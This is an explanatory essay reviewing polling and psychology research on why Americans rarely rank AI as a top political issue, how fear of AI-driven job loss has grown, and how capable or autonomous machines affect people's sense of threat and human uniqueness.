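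AI may rank low because voters have more pressing problems. The United States had been at war with Iran since February, which had driven up fuel prices. A tax credit that helped 22 million people pay for health insurance had expired at the end of 2025, and the health research organisation KFF estimated that subsidised customers would pay 114% more on average to keep the same plan. Vanguard cites a survey in which 57% of respondents put groceries, fuel or utility bills among their top three issues.

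A more ambitious version of this explanation, the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis from psychological research on risk, is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they become more worried about one danger they become less worried about others. If so, the war and the rise in fuel prices should have made Americans less worried about other things, including AI.

Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) gives some evidence against the idea that people have a fixed pool of worry, in which more concern about one problem should mean less about at least one other. The share of Americans who were very concerned about fuel and energy prices rose from 43% in January to 74% in early October. Over the same months, the share also rose for the price of food and consumer goods (66% to 73%), housing (62% to 66%), people being unable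 to find work (45% to 48%), and the stock market (up one point to 21%).

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that these are all one worry. Expensive fuel raises the cost of transporting food, and someone who is short of money will worry about the rent as well as the petrol. A fairer test would check whether people worried less about an unrelated danger, such as a pandemic, as fuel prices rose.

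Terrorism provides better evidence for the hypothesis. In the Gallup poll that began on 7 September 2001, 39% of Americans named an economic problem as the country's most important. In October, after the attacks of 11 September, only 20% did. *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (GZERO Media, 2026) reports that 46% named terrorism by then. The country was in recession that autumn, so an economic recovery can't explain the drop. By January 2002, the share naming an economic problem had risen to 33%.

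Most cases are harder to interpret than that one. Between February and May 2026, for example, the share of Gallup's respondents who named immigration fell from 20% to 8%, while the share who named economic issues rose from 25% to 37%. Economic concerns may have displaced immigration, but February may also just have been an unusual month, since only 10% had named immigration in January.

The rise in all of Pew's figures and the fall in Gallup's economic answers in 2001 are compatible if people have limited attention but not limited worry. A new danger can then replace an old one in someone's answer to Gallup even though they are as worried about the old one as before.

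Competition of this kind could keep AI out of Gallup's results, but the war and fuel prices can't be the main reason, because technology was already below half a per cent in January, before the war began and when almost nobody mentioned fuel. People could still be naming older concerns instead, such as inflation, immigration and dislike of the government. A pollster could test this by asking people to set those problems aside and name the next most important one. If few people named AI even then, competition would not be the explanation.

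### Whether people feel powerless

People often give high priority to problems they can't control. In AP-NORC's survey, 64% of adults counted the war with Iran among the most important issues in their vote, though an ordinary voter has no more say over the war than over an AI company. Some people may leave AI off their list because they see no point in dwelling on a danger they can do nothing about, but this seems a weak explanation for its low ranking overall.

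People can vote against the party that started a war, but it is much less clear whom to vote against over AI. They may not think of something as a political priority until they know which politician to blame for it. This lack of political choices is a more plausible explanation than a feeling of helplessness.

A Quinnipiac University poll from late September found that 91% of Americans considered guardrails on AI important and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes. People who had given up on controlling AI would probably have been less enthusiastic, although people can support safety standards without expecting them to work.

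Being able to act on a problem evidently isn't enough to make it a priority. Data centres are the part of AI that ordinary people can most easily do something about, since they can object at council meetings. In the same poll, 72% opposed building one in their community. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, says AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". But only 30% of voters told Gallup that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote, one point more than said the same of climate change, which came last.

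An experiment could test the explanation more directly. A pollster would tell a randomly chosen half of the respondents that Congress was about to hold a close vote on AI safety. The other half would read about a close vote on another subject, because any mention of AI would remind people of it. The pollster would then ask everyone for their top two issues. If powerlessness matters, more people in the first half should name AI.

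### Belief or mood

Many people who call extinction likely may also not really believe it. They may be using the question to express dislike of AI, distrust of the companies that make it or pessimism about the future in general. Pessimism was common in 2026. Brenan (2026), in *U.S. Satisfaction Drops to 18% as Republicans' Mood Sours*, reports that few Americans were satisfied with the way things were going in November.

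Answers about the economy show how strongly feelings can affect a survey. In September 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 10% of Republicans and 41% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that economic conditions were excellent or good. By April 2025, under Donald Trump, those figures were 36% and 11%. The national figure hardly changed, going from 25% to 23%. Prices and wages can't have improved that much for one party's supporters while getting that much worse for the other's, so many people must have answered partly to support or oppose the president.

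If feelings about a president can sway answers to a question about present conditions, which people can check against their own bills, they can surely sway answers about the future of AI. This would also explain why The Argument found that voters who said they expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to prioritise AI, since people have no reason to prioritise a disaster they don't really expect.

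A belief can be sincere and still rank low among a person's priorities. People know that they will die, yet most still give much of their attention to everyday tasks. Voters also neglect widely acknowledged problems, such as the national debt. To separate belief from mood, a pollster could interview the same people again a few weeks later, since a belief should be steadier. It would also help to ask whether they had spent time or money acting on the belief, for example by writing to a member of Congress. Someone who thinks extinction is likely but has never mentioned it to a friend probably doesn't believe it in the same way that she believes her rent is due.

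### Distance from everyday life

The comparison with the national debt suggests that AI also ranks low because people don't run into the danger in their daily lives. In an October 2026 poll of 2,527 registered voters for the news service The Center Square, only 13% put the debt and government spending among their top three issues, while 46% chose inflation. Rowland (2026), in *Poll: Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns, National Debt Near The Bottom*, notes that the government had just spent more than a trillion dollars in a year on interest, more than it spent on defence. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, told Rowland that price increases are "immediate. We all feel them", whereas people don't think about the debt day to day.

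Climate change is another widely shared fear that ranks low among public priorities. In Gallup's open-ended results for August and September, the environment and climate change together drew 1%, the same as technology. Large majorities can worry about such dangers when a pollster brings them up, but on most days nothing reminds them.

Distance could mean that the danger lies many years ahead, or that people have not yet experienced any part of it. Experience seems to matter more than the number of years. The median American in the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey expected superintelligence within five years, though people might expect the catastrophe much later. The share of voters naming inflation as a top-three issue rose five points between August and October 2026, even though the latest official annual rate was 3.4% both times. Petrol prices rose by 9.1% in September alone, and voters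 probably noticed that more than the official rate.

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs explain their poll in a similar way, arguing that AI's dangers stay theoretical for voters who don't see its effects in their own lives. Consistent with this, voters in the poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

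Jain compares AI to abortion. Polls had long shown that Americans did not want the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected the right to abortion, but they gave little sign of how badly overturning it would hurt Republicans until the court did so in 2022. He thinks opinion on AI could shift just as abruptly once people feel its effects.

The comparison works better for unemployment than for extinction. People who lose their jobs to AI can vote against the politicians they blame at the next election, but nobody would be left to vote after extinction. If people prioritize a danger only after experiencing it, extinction risk could become a priority only through a lesser event, such as a disaster that people took as a warning. Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make extinction risk a priority.

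Pollsters could fairly easily test how much the expected date matters. They could ask people who think extinction is likely when they expect it, then compare the priorities of those who say 2030 with those who say 2100. They could also change the last word of Gallup's question from "today" to "in the next twenty years". If far more people then named AI, it would show that many had already been worried about it but had left it out because Gallup asked about the present.

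## How the fear of losing work to AI has grown

Of the ways AI could replace people, losing work is the easiest for them to notice in their own lives. A translator knows whether her agency still sends her manuals to translate, and if it stops, she can ask why. If people treat a danger as a priority only once they experience it, the fear of losing work should grow before the fear of extinction does.

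### Workers who fear becoming obsolete

Gallup has tracked this fear since 2017. It asks employed Americans whether they are worried about several things happening to them personally in the near future, including a layoff, a pay cut and their job becoming "obsolete because of technology". The share worried about obsolescence rose from 13% in 2017 to 22% in 2023. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) puts the latest figure at 27%, seven points higher than a year earlier.

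| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers worried that technology will make their job obsolete | 13% | 15% | 17% | 15% | 22% | 20% | 27% |

The August 2026 survey included only 507 workers, for whom Gallup gives a margin of error of up to six points. Chance could therefore explain much of a seven-point rise in one year, but is unlikely to explain the twelve-point rise since 2021. A Gallup survey of 23,717 workers (Sanders, 2026) also found an increase. In February 2026, 18% of them thought that technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025 (LatestLY, 2026). Because this sample was so large, its margin of error was under one point. In most of its workforce surveys since 2023, however, Gallup found that only 3% or 4% of workers called losing their job "very likely".

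Almost all of the rise in worry between 2021 and 2023 came from college graduates. In Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* (2023), the share of graduates who were worried rose from 8% to 20%, close to the share of other workers, which stayed at about 24%. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent text and computer code, between the two surveys. Gallup asks about "technology", which could mean a warehouse robot or a self-service till, but the timing and the kind of worker affected both point to AI. The headline of The Star's *Fear of being made obsolete grips college-educated US workers* (2023) is rather strong, since four out of five graduates were not worried.

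Since 2023, the fear has grown about equally among U.S. workers with and without a degree. dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* (2026) reports that 25% of graduates and 29% of workers without a degree are worried, up five points in each group. It also reports that 34% of workers aged 18 to 44 are worried, compared with 19% of those aged 45 and over. Many older workers presumably expect to retire before a machine can do their job.

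Income made at least as much difference as age in 2023. Among workers with a household income under $50,000, 36% were worried, compared with 17% of those with $100,000 or more. Gallup interviewed only 80 people in the poorer group, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the gap is evidence against the idea that AI mainly frightens well-paid professionals.

### Fewer jobs for the country

People are much more pessimistic about jobs in general. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked adults what AI would do to jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. The share expecting more jobs was 5% both times, while the share expecting little difference fell from 14% to 10% and the share who weren't sure fell from 16% to 14%. Over the same two years, the share of Americans who felt more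 concerned than excited about AI rose by only one point.

In a May poll of 2,064 adults, CBS News (2026) found that most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Large majorities thought that one reason AI companies encourage people to use AI is to replace human workers. Two thirds doubted that government policy would make sure AI was used appropriately. These people were especially likely to expect job losses, so distrust may account for some of the pessimism.

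In August 2025, Reuters (2025) reported that 71% of Americans were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently". Pew's 2026 figure is the same only by coincidence. Almost anyone would dislike seeing "too many" people out of work, so respondents could share the concern without expecting it to happen.

Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026), a survey of 37 countries, found that people were generally more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it. In some countries, including India, Canada, France, Singapore, Sweden, Indonesia and Malaysia, people under 35 were more likely than people over 50 to expect fewer jobs, according to Financial Express' *AI job fears rise among young adults*.

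In the CBS poll, by contrast, younger Americans were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. Yet younger American workers are much more worried about their own jobs. A retired person can predict mass unemployment without having a job to lose, while a 25-year-old who expects only moderate losses may still worry that hers will be among them.

### Other people's jobs and one's own

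In 2026, 71% of American adults expected fewer jobs, but only 27% of workers worried about becoming obsolete. Both answers can be reasonable. If AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs, but most of the workers who hadn't worried about losing theirs would still have them.

The two questions also cover different periods, as Pew asked about the next 20 years and Gallup about the near future. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (2025) allows a fairer comparison because it covers workers' own prospects in the long run. About a third of the 5,273 workers surveyed in October 2024 expected AI to mean fewer job opportunities for them. Two months earlier, 64% of adults had expected fewer jobs in the country, so a gap of about 30 points remains.

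People may worry less about their own jobs than about jobs in general partly because they are optimistic about themselves. If workers expected on average that AI would eliminate a fifth of all jobs, but gave their own job only a one-in-twenty chance of going, they would be too optimistic as a group, unless employers mostly cut jobs by not replacing people who left. Polls that only count how many people are worried can't reveal this optimism, because they don't record how large a loss each person expects.

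Workers don't seem especially confident about their jobs in general. *People at Work 2026, job insecurity* (Hayes and Northup, 2026) reports that only 22% of workers worldwide strongly agreed in 2025 that their job was safe from elimination, little changed from 2024. "Strongly agreed" is a strict standard, and some of these workers may worry more about their employer going bankrupt than about AI. Americans sounded calmer when asked how concerned they were. In a Fox News poll cited in SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work*, 69% of employed voters were unconcerned about losing their job in the next five years.

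People also know their own work better than anyone else's. A school secretary may spend half her day calming parents and looking for lost coats, which no chatbot can do. She may think an accountant just adds up numbers, which a computer can do, though the accountant may spend much of the week persuading clients to find their receipts. If this explanation is right, people should exaggerate the danger to other people's jobs and judge the danger to their own more accurately. The graduates' answers in Gallup's survey fit this fairly well, since few of them worried until a machine could do some of their work.

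Slow adoption probably keeps personal fear down as well. About half of American workers used AI at work once a year at most, according to LatestLY, and SAN reports that 41% said their organisation had adopted it. In those organisations, 23% of workers thought they were likely to lose their job to technology within five years. The figure for all workers was 18%, so it must have been about 15% elsewhere. Fear is therefore higher where employers have adopted AI, but the difference is small. Even if every workplace reached 23%, personal fear would remain far below the share of people who expect fewer jobs overall.

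### Trying the technology first-hand

Trying AI might frighten workers by showing them what it can do. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) tested this in an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom in July 2023, when few workplaces had adopted chatbots.

All participants had a ChatGPT account, but most used it rarely or never. They did three tasks similar to those in many office jobs: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a complicated text. The researchers encouraged about half of the participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. Everyone then answered questions about their job, AI and politics.

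People who had used ChatGPT were no more likely on average to expect to lose their job to technology or to someone with better technological skills. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to think that AI would benefit them and that it had more benefits than drawbacks. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. This makes it less likely that using AI caused the greater worry about extinction among frequent users in YouGov's 2023 poll.

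The results differed from the average in some groups. Among people without a university degree, the share who feared losing their job to a more skilled person rose from 6% to 14% after using ChatGPT. Among women it fell from 13% to 7%, while among men it rose from 8% to 10%. Few people in each group were worried, and the researchers compared many groups and questions, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The rise among people without a degree is worth testing again because, if real, it would mean that a demonstration that reassures some workers can alarm others.

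Using ChatGPT also made participants more supportive of government-funded training and led them to place themselves further left politically. The researchers call their explanation "sociotropic", meaning that people judge a change by its effects on society as well as on themselves. Someone who expects to benefit from AI may still want help for the people it puts out of work.

In Gallup's workforce surveys between 2023 and early 2026, by contrast, workers who used AI frequently were more afraid of losing their jobs. Gallup did not find this link where management was well structured. Unlike the British researchers, Gallup did not randomly assign who used AI, so people may use it most in the jobs where it works best, which are also the jobs most at risk. Months of use may also teach workers more than half an hour does, such as how much of their working week the software can take over. And the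 AI systems of 2026 were much more capable than those of July 2023. The experiment is good evidence that trying a chatbot for the first time didn't frighten most people that summer, but it can't show how they would react to a system that does most of their job.

### Why politicians have left the fear alone

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) investigated why no party had campaigned against AI even though so many people expected job losses. They registered the plan for their experiment in advance and surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024.

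Respondents knew little about the technology, even though the researchers paid for correct answers. Only about 12% could estimate the number of industrial robots per thousand workers in their country to within five, and most guessed too high. When asked how chatbots such as ChatGPT work, 24% correctly chose prediction over fixed rules or a form of intelligence that copies the human brain. Random guessing would have produced about 33%, so many people had a wrong idea of how chatbots work rather than no idea.

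Still, 66% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs within five years, while 24% expected it to increase them. When people described the effects of AI and automation in their own words, only 37% gave pessimistic answers, and 30% said they didn't know or wrote something the researchers could not classify. Much of the pessimism in polls about jobs may therefore come from people who have no settled view until they see a list of answers.

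The researchers then showed most respondents one of three statements by a fictitious politician and used the rest as a control group. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and automation and to protect workers. Respondents had to answer questions about their statement correctly before continuing.

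In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one, which predicted a boom, lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they gave their reasons. Its effect on which policies they wanted was less clear. For example, all three statements slightly increased support for redistribution.

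Respondents could also choose an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition to sign on Change.org. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one. The optimistic statement reduced that by about 3 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5, while the pessimistic statement had no significant effect. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad, because there is no good evidence that the pessimistic statement made people less willing to act.

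Nearly 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The polling company allowed the link only at the end of the survey, when some people may have been tired. Still, signing takes very little effort, and at least nine in ten of those who said they would sign didn't. The researchers calculate that 3% of the American population would mean 6.8 million signatures, but that would require everyone in the country to take the survey first.

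The statements mostly weakened people's existing views. The pessimistic statement made optimists more concerned about job losses, and the optimistic one made pessimists less concerned. None of the statements significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job. In a follow-up of 2,991 people about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. By then, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed, which may have shifted respondents' attention to other political issues.

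Battiston and colleagues conclude that AI had not polarised politics partly because arguments about it moved people towards the middle. A populist party gains little from an extreme position if hardly anyone wants one. For mainstream parties, the difficulty was that fear of AI did not clearly increase support for their usual policies, such as redistribution from the centre-left. Politicians also couldn't tell who would gain or lose from AI, so they didn't know which voters to court. This supports the idea that AI ranks low among voters' priorities partly because politicians have given them no distinct positions to choose between.

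The experiment's weakness is that it used a fictitious politician. Voters often take positions from their own party, so the experiment can't show what would happen if Trump, for instance, campaigned for a ban on AI in offices. It also took place in 2024, and by October 2026 more Democratic than Republican voters called AI very important to their vote, although they didn't necessarily want different policies. Even in 2024, the politician's statements increased polarisation among people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI. The moderate majority that the researchers found may not last if AI affects many more jobs.

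### Earlier alarms and present losses

Adams (2023), in *Thanks to AI, more U.S. workers worry that technology threatens their jobs*, calls the worry about technology taking jobs "as old as capitalism" and gives the example of a 1966 film about the mainframe computer. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines more than a century earlier. In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment", and during the Depression many people blamed machines for the lack of work. Mass unemployment ended in the 1940s, although the machines remained. Americans became alarmed about automation again in the early 1960s, but by the end of that decade unemployment was below 4%.

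Both alarms faded without mass permanent unemployment, which is a good reason to doubt anyone who says a new machine will soon end work. Still, some people lost a trade at fifty and never found another as good. The precedent is weaker for AI that could do nearly everything people do. Workers displaced by earlier machines could move to jobs that no machine could do, but fewer such jobs would remain as AI improved.

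Workers' fear of layoffs can rise quickly when jobs disappear. Gallup's *Worker Job Security Concerns Spike to New Highs* reports that the share of workers worried about being laid off doubled from 15% to 31% in the year to August 2009, as unemployment rose from 5.8% to above 9%. By 2014, the share had fallen to 19%. dpa-AFX reports that in 2026 the fear of obsolescence reached a new high while workers' other job worries were stable. Most workers who fear AI are therefore probably thinking about what it might do later, and personal fear could rise much faster if large layoffs began.

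The employment evidence so far gives limited support to the fear. According to dpa-AFX, measured job losses remained modest in September 2026, and Hayes and Northup describe worldwide unemployment as the lowest in decades. But in the first quarter of 2026, 21% of American workers told Gallup that their employer was cutting staff, according to HR Dive. That share had nearly tripled between the second quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025 before levelling off, and it was smaller than the 34% whose employer was expanding. Employers cut staff for many reasons and don't always tell workers when AI is one of them, so these figures can't show how many jobs AI has taken. They would also miss some of the harm if companies used AI to avoid hiring beginners, because that involves no layoffs.

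## What happens when machines match abilities people think of as human

Most people lose no income when a machine writes a decent poem, but some of them still find it unsettling. Psychologists were studying this kind of unease years before ChatGPT, mostly in people's reactions to robots. They took their main ideas from research on how groups of people see one another.

Villagers see newcomers as a realistic threat if they expect rents to rise, and as an identity threat if they worry that nobody will speak the local dialect in twenty years. People like their own group to be different from others, so another group can seem threatening because it is similar.

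*The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) adapted questionnaires about ethnic and national groups to ask about robots. People rated five statements about realistic threat, including that robots were causing job losses and that robots would endanger human safety in the long run. They rated another five about identity threat, including that advances in robotics threatened human uniqueness. People who scored high on one scale tended to score high on the other (a correlation of 0.65).

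The comparison between robots and rival groups has limits. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) points out that AI isn't quite like an invading tribe, because people created it to resemble themselves. Villagers can also ask an invading tribe what it wants, but it makes little sense to ask this of a robot vacuum cleaner.

### Robots that look human

Yogeeswaran's team showed 311 Americans a four-minute video that looked like a documentary about robots. It included an interview with one of two robots. Geminoid HI-2 is an android with hair, skin and clothes that looks like its engineer. NAO has a roughly human shape but is clearly a machine. Both spoke with the same recorded voice.

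In about half of the interviews, the robot claimed that new robots could beat humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, and the narrator repeated the claim. In the others, the robot and narrator said only that new robots could do these things. Participants then answered questions about robots in general. The table gives their average answers, on scales from 1 to 7 for threat and from 1 to 10 for support.

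| Robot in the video | Realistic threat | Identity threat | Support for robotics research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android that outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Android, no comparison with humans | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| NAO that outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| NAO, no comparison with humans | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

Robots seemed more threatening only when the android outperformed humans. Identity threat was then 0.91 points higher than when NAO made the same claims, or about 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). With NAO, outperforming humans made no significant difference to either kind of threat. The researchers had expected superior ability to increase threat regardless of which robot had it.

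Combining human looks with superior ability had a real but modest effect, explaining about 2% of the variation in each kind of threat. The evidence on support for research was weaker, and some of the differences in support could easily be due to chance. The two robots may also have differed in how friendly or repulsive they seemed, so human likeness may not be the whole explanation.

If machines threatened people's identity only when they had a human face, a chatbot that outperformed people at office work should threaten nobody's. But a chatbot can still seem human through fluent conversation, which this experiment didn't vary.

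### Machines that act on their own

*Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) tested whether people feel more threatened by robots that act independently. Participants in the United States watched robots perform various tasks. The researchers presented the robots either as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, or as able only to follow them.

People who saw the autonomous robots reported higher levels of both realistic threat and identity threat. They also viewed robots more negatively and were more opposed to robotics research. Realistic threat often accounted for more of this change in attitudes than identity threat did, so people seem to have worried at least as much about what such robots might do to them as about what the robots implied about being human.

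However, the video combined autonomy with possible disobedience. Autonomy alone can be harmless, as in a vacuum cleaner that chooses its own route, but a robot that can ignore an order to stop is obviously dangerous.

In the first experiment in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025), 254 American adults read about Corion, a fictional software assistant that does calculations and summarises information. In one version, Corion can't turn itself on. In the other, it turns itself on when a cool breeze enters the room, stops its calculations and spends a long time reading about wind and heat.

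Reading about even this harmless independence made people see AI in general as more harmful, though the effect was small (0.28 standard deviations). In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had read about the autonomous Corion would see more harm about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the description had made no difference.

Unlike the 2017 robot video, the story of Corion had no significant effect on policy views. But Pauketat and colleagues asked about bans on advanced AI, including one on "AI-enhanced humans", which has little to do with an office assistant. People might react differently to a proposal to limit what assistants can do without permission.

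In four experiments with 2,702 people, autonomy increased the perceived threat from AI more than sentience (the capacity to sense and feel) did. The finding about robots therefore seems to hold for software without a body.

### Two meanings of "AI effect"

People may also respond to capable machines by changing their idea of what is special about humans. In 2023, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin called one such change the "AI effect". People already used that term for the habit of no longer counting a task as intelligence once a machine can do it.

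Chess is the usual older example. People used to treat playing it well as a sign of a powerful mind, but once computers could beat the world champion, it was easy to dismiss chess as calculation. Monin told Simmons he had noticed the same reaction to newer systems. People responded to each advance by saying "that's not real intelligence, it's just mimicry and pattern matching", although people also learn by imitation.

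Deciding that a task doesn't require intelligence after a machine has done it can be an honest change of mind rather than self-deception. Before anyone had built a strong chess program, it was reasonable to think that playing chess well required something like general intelligence. People learned from the programs that it doesn't. The habit becomes suspicious when someone dismisses every new achievement this way without saying what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent.

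Santoro and Monin studied people's view of humans instead. They listed 20 human attributes, ten of which they thought humans shared with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten, which they considered distinctively human, included having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. They checked the list with 200 people, who rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but only slightly so on the shared ones.

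Santoro and Monin ran five studies with 5,111 people in total. In the main test, about 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential various attributes were to being human. Those who had read about AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential. In a later experiment, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

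They had also expected people to rate the shared attributes as less essential after reading about AI, but people didn't, and they still thought logic was an important part of being human. This is consistent with the older AI effect, because someone can value human logic while insisting that a computer's logic isn't real logic.

Santoro and Monin suspect that AI threatens people's sense of being unique, and that people respond by emphasising what machines lack. But people who don't feel threatened could give the same answers, because reading about what computers do well may remind them of what computers can't do.

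### Whether thinking still counts as human

A later Chinese study, *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), did find that people attached less importance to a threatened ability. The ability was agency, by which the researchers meant the capacity for thought and action, including planning and communication. They ran three online experiments with 920 people.

In the first experiment, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, 80 read that robots were still primitive, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and 80 read nothing. They all then rated seven abilities on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 after the ChatGPT text, 5.20 after the Roomba text, and 5.01 without a text. The averages for the two texts differed by 0.59 standard deviations.

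The second experiment, with 350 people, produced a similar result. It also measured how strongly people felt that the boundary between humans and machines was blurring, a form of identity threat. This feeling was 0.84 standard deviations stronger after people read the text about ChatGPT, but it statistically accounted for only about a fifth of the change in agency ratings.

These ratings are hard to interpret because the question compared humans with robots. Someone who has just read that robots are excellent planners has a good reason to say that planning is essential for robots, which moves her answer away from the human end of the scale even if she thinks planning is as important to human life as before. Every group's average also stayed above the midpoint of 4, so people still considered agency somewhat more essential for humans than for robots.

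Xu and colleagues have another explanation for why earlier research didn't find this shift. They argue that it asked about abilities people had long thought of as shared with machines, such as computation and detecting sounds. This fits some of Santoro and Monin's attributes but not all, since their list also included using language. The difference in the questions seems at least as likely an explanation. The country may also matter, because Xu's team surveyed only Chinese participants.

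In the 2016 robot research, superior ability made robots more threatening only if they looked human, whereas in the 2025 Chinese experiments, reading about capable systems such as ChatGPT was enough to make people feel that the boundary between humans and machines was blurring. But the researchers compared ChatGPT with a vacuum cleaner, and the people who read about ChatGPT had just learned how capable machines were. None of these experiments applied the 2016 design to chatbots by varying both whether the chatbot had a human or mechanical manner and how well it performed.

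### How a new boundary could calm people

Both AI effects could make people less alarmed as machines improve. Someone who decides that a chatbot doesn't really think, or that love was always what mattered about being human, doesn't have to conclude that machines are overtaking her.

The third experiment by Xu's team gives some support to this idea. All 330 participants read about advances in robots. Some then read that the robots' behaviour showed human-like agency, and others read that it didn't, because fundamentally different mechanisms produced it. People who read the second argument, which is much like Monin's refrain about pattern matching, scored 4.02 out of 7 for feeling that the boundary was blurring, compared with 5.66 for the others.

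The experiment had no group that read neither argument, so it can't show how much one argument reassured people and how much the other alarmed them. Participants may also have repeated what they had just read. A calming effect would require people to feel less threatened after changing their view of what makes humans special, and the researchers didn't check whether they did.

A new boundary between humans and machines, based on feeling, can at most protect people's sense of being special. A call-centre worker who is certain that machines will never feel love could still lose her job to one. Feelings also have little to do with existential risk, because the danger of a superintelligence would come from abilities such as planning and persuasion. People who decide that only feeling matters could therefore become less worried without being any safer.

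Feeling is a convenient place to draw the boundary between humans and machines because people attribute almost no feeling to machines. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* explains that people expect machines to plan and carry out tasks, so a capable machine still fits their idea of a machine, but one that feels does not. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities, and ChatGPT scored about as low as a rock on the capacity for pleasure and pain.

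This boundary might not hold if machines seemed to have feelings. In another of Pauketat's experiments, people shown a version of Corion that took intense pleasure in the cool breeze saw AI as more harmful (by 0.32 standard deviations) and were more supportive of bans on advanced AI (by 0.30) than people shown a version that felt nothing. But the effects of sentience on perceived threat and support for bans were inconsistent across the three experiments that varied it.

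People may also respond to such machines by thinking less of humans. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that AI with social and emotional abilities led participants to see real people as less human and to treat them worse. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the researchers theorized that people group such a system with humans, and its lesser mind then lowers their view of the whole group. When the system had abilities no human could have, people contrasted it with humans instead. Santoro and Monin's result may therefore depend on AI still seeming clearly different from people.

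### Poems and pictures

Many people probably now see machines match humans at creative work, which they had thought of as a human ability, but the experiments on threat barely cover it. The robots in the 2016 study boasted about tennis and chess. Santoro and Monin's list includes a sense of humour but not imagination or making art, and Xu's team asked about general abilities such as thought.

Researchers could easily test whether knowing that a machine wrote a poem causes identity threat. They could give people poems by ChatGPT, tell only half of the readers who wrote them, and measure identity threat afterwards. It wouldn't be enough to ask whether the readers who knew liked the poems less, because a reader may rate a machine's love poem lower on the grounds that nobody was in love, without feeling threatened by it.

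The essayist Arbesman thinks people shouldn't base their sense of humanity on being unique, because that uniqueness might disappear. He suggests valuing what people care about most, whether or not a machine can do it. He notes that plenty of other people can write poetry, and that has never stopped anyone from enjoying it.

This is sensible advice for an amateur poet, whose poems were never the best in the world. It is less helpful to someone who sells poems for greeting cards, or who started writing because she was better at it than everyone she knew.

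### How long the effects last

The experiments show that a short text or video can change how people rate machines and humans soon afterwards, but not that people go on fearing replacement. Someone who agrees that robots threaten human uniqueness just after seeing an android in a video may have stopped thinking about it ten minutes later.

Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened, and whether people will eventually get used to advances in AI. The 2023 British experiment with ChatGPT gives a reason to doubt that routine users still feel threatened. Its participants used ChatGPT to improve an email, which is very different from reading about a powerful machine, and they became less likely to call AI a serious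 threat to humanity.

To find out whether the effects last, researchers would have to question the same people again after several weeks. They could also check whether those who had come to value love and humour more were less worried about AI by then. That would test whether changing the boundary calms people, or whether they change it because they are still worried.

### How much agency people attribute to AI

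If autonomy makes machines seem threatening, people's fear of AI may depend on how much autonomy they think it already has. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, participants rated AI systems' ability to plan and act somewhere between that of inanimate objects and ants. They were more willing to hold the systems morally responsible than to credit them with this ability. They rated the highest-scoring system, a self-driving Tesla, about as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

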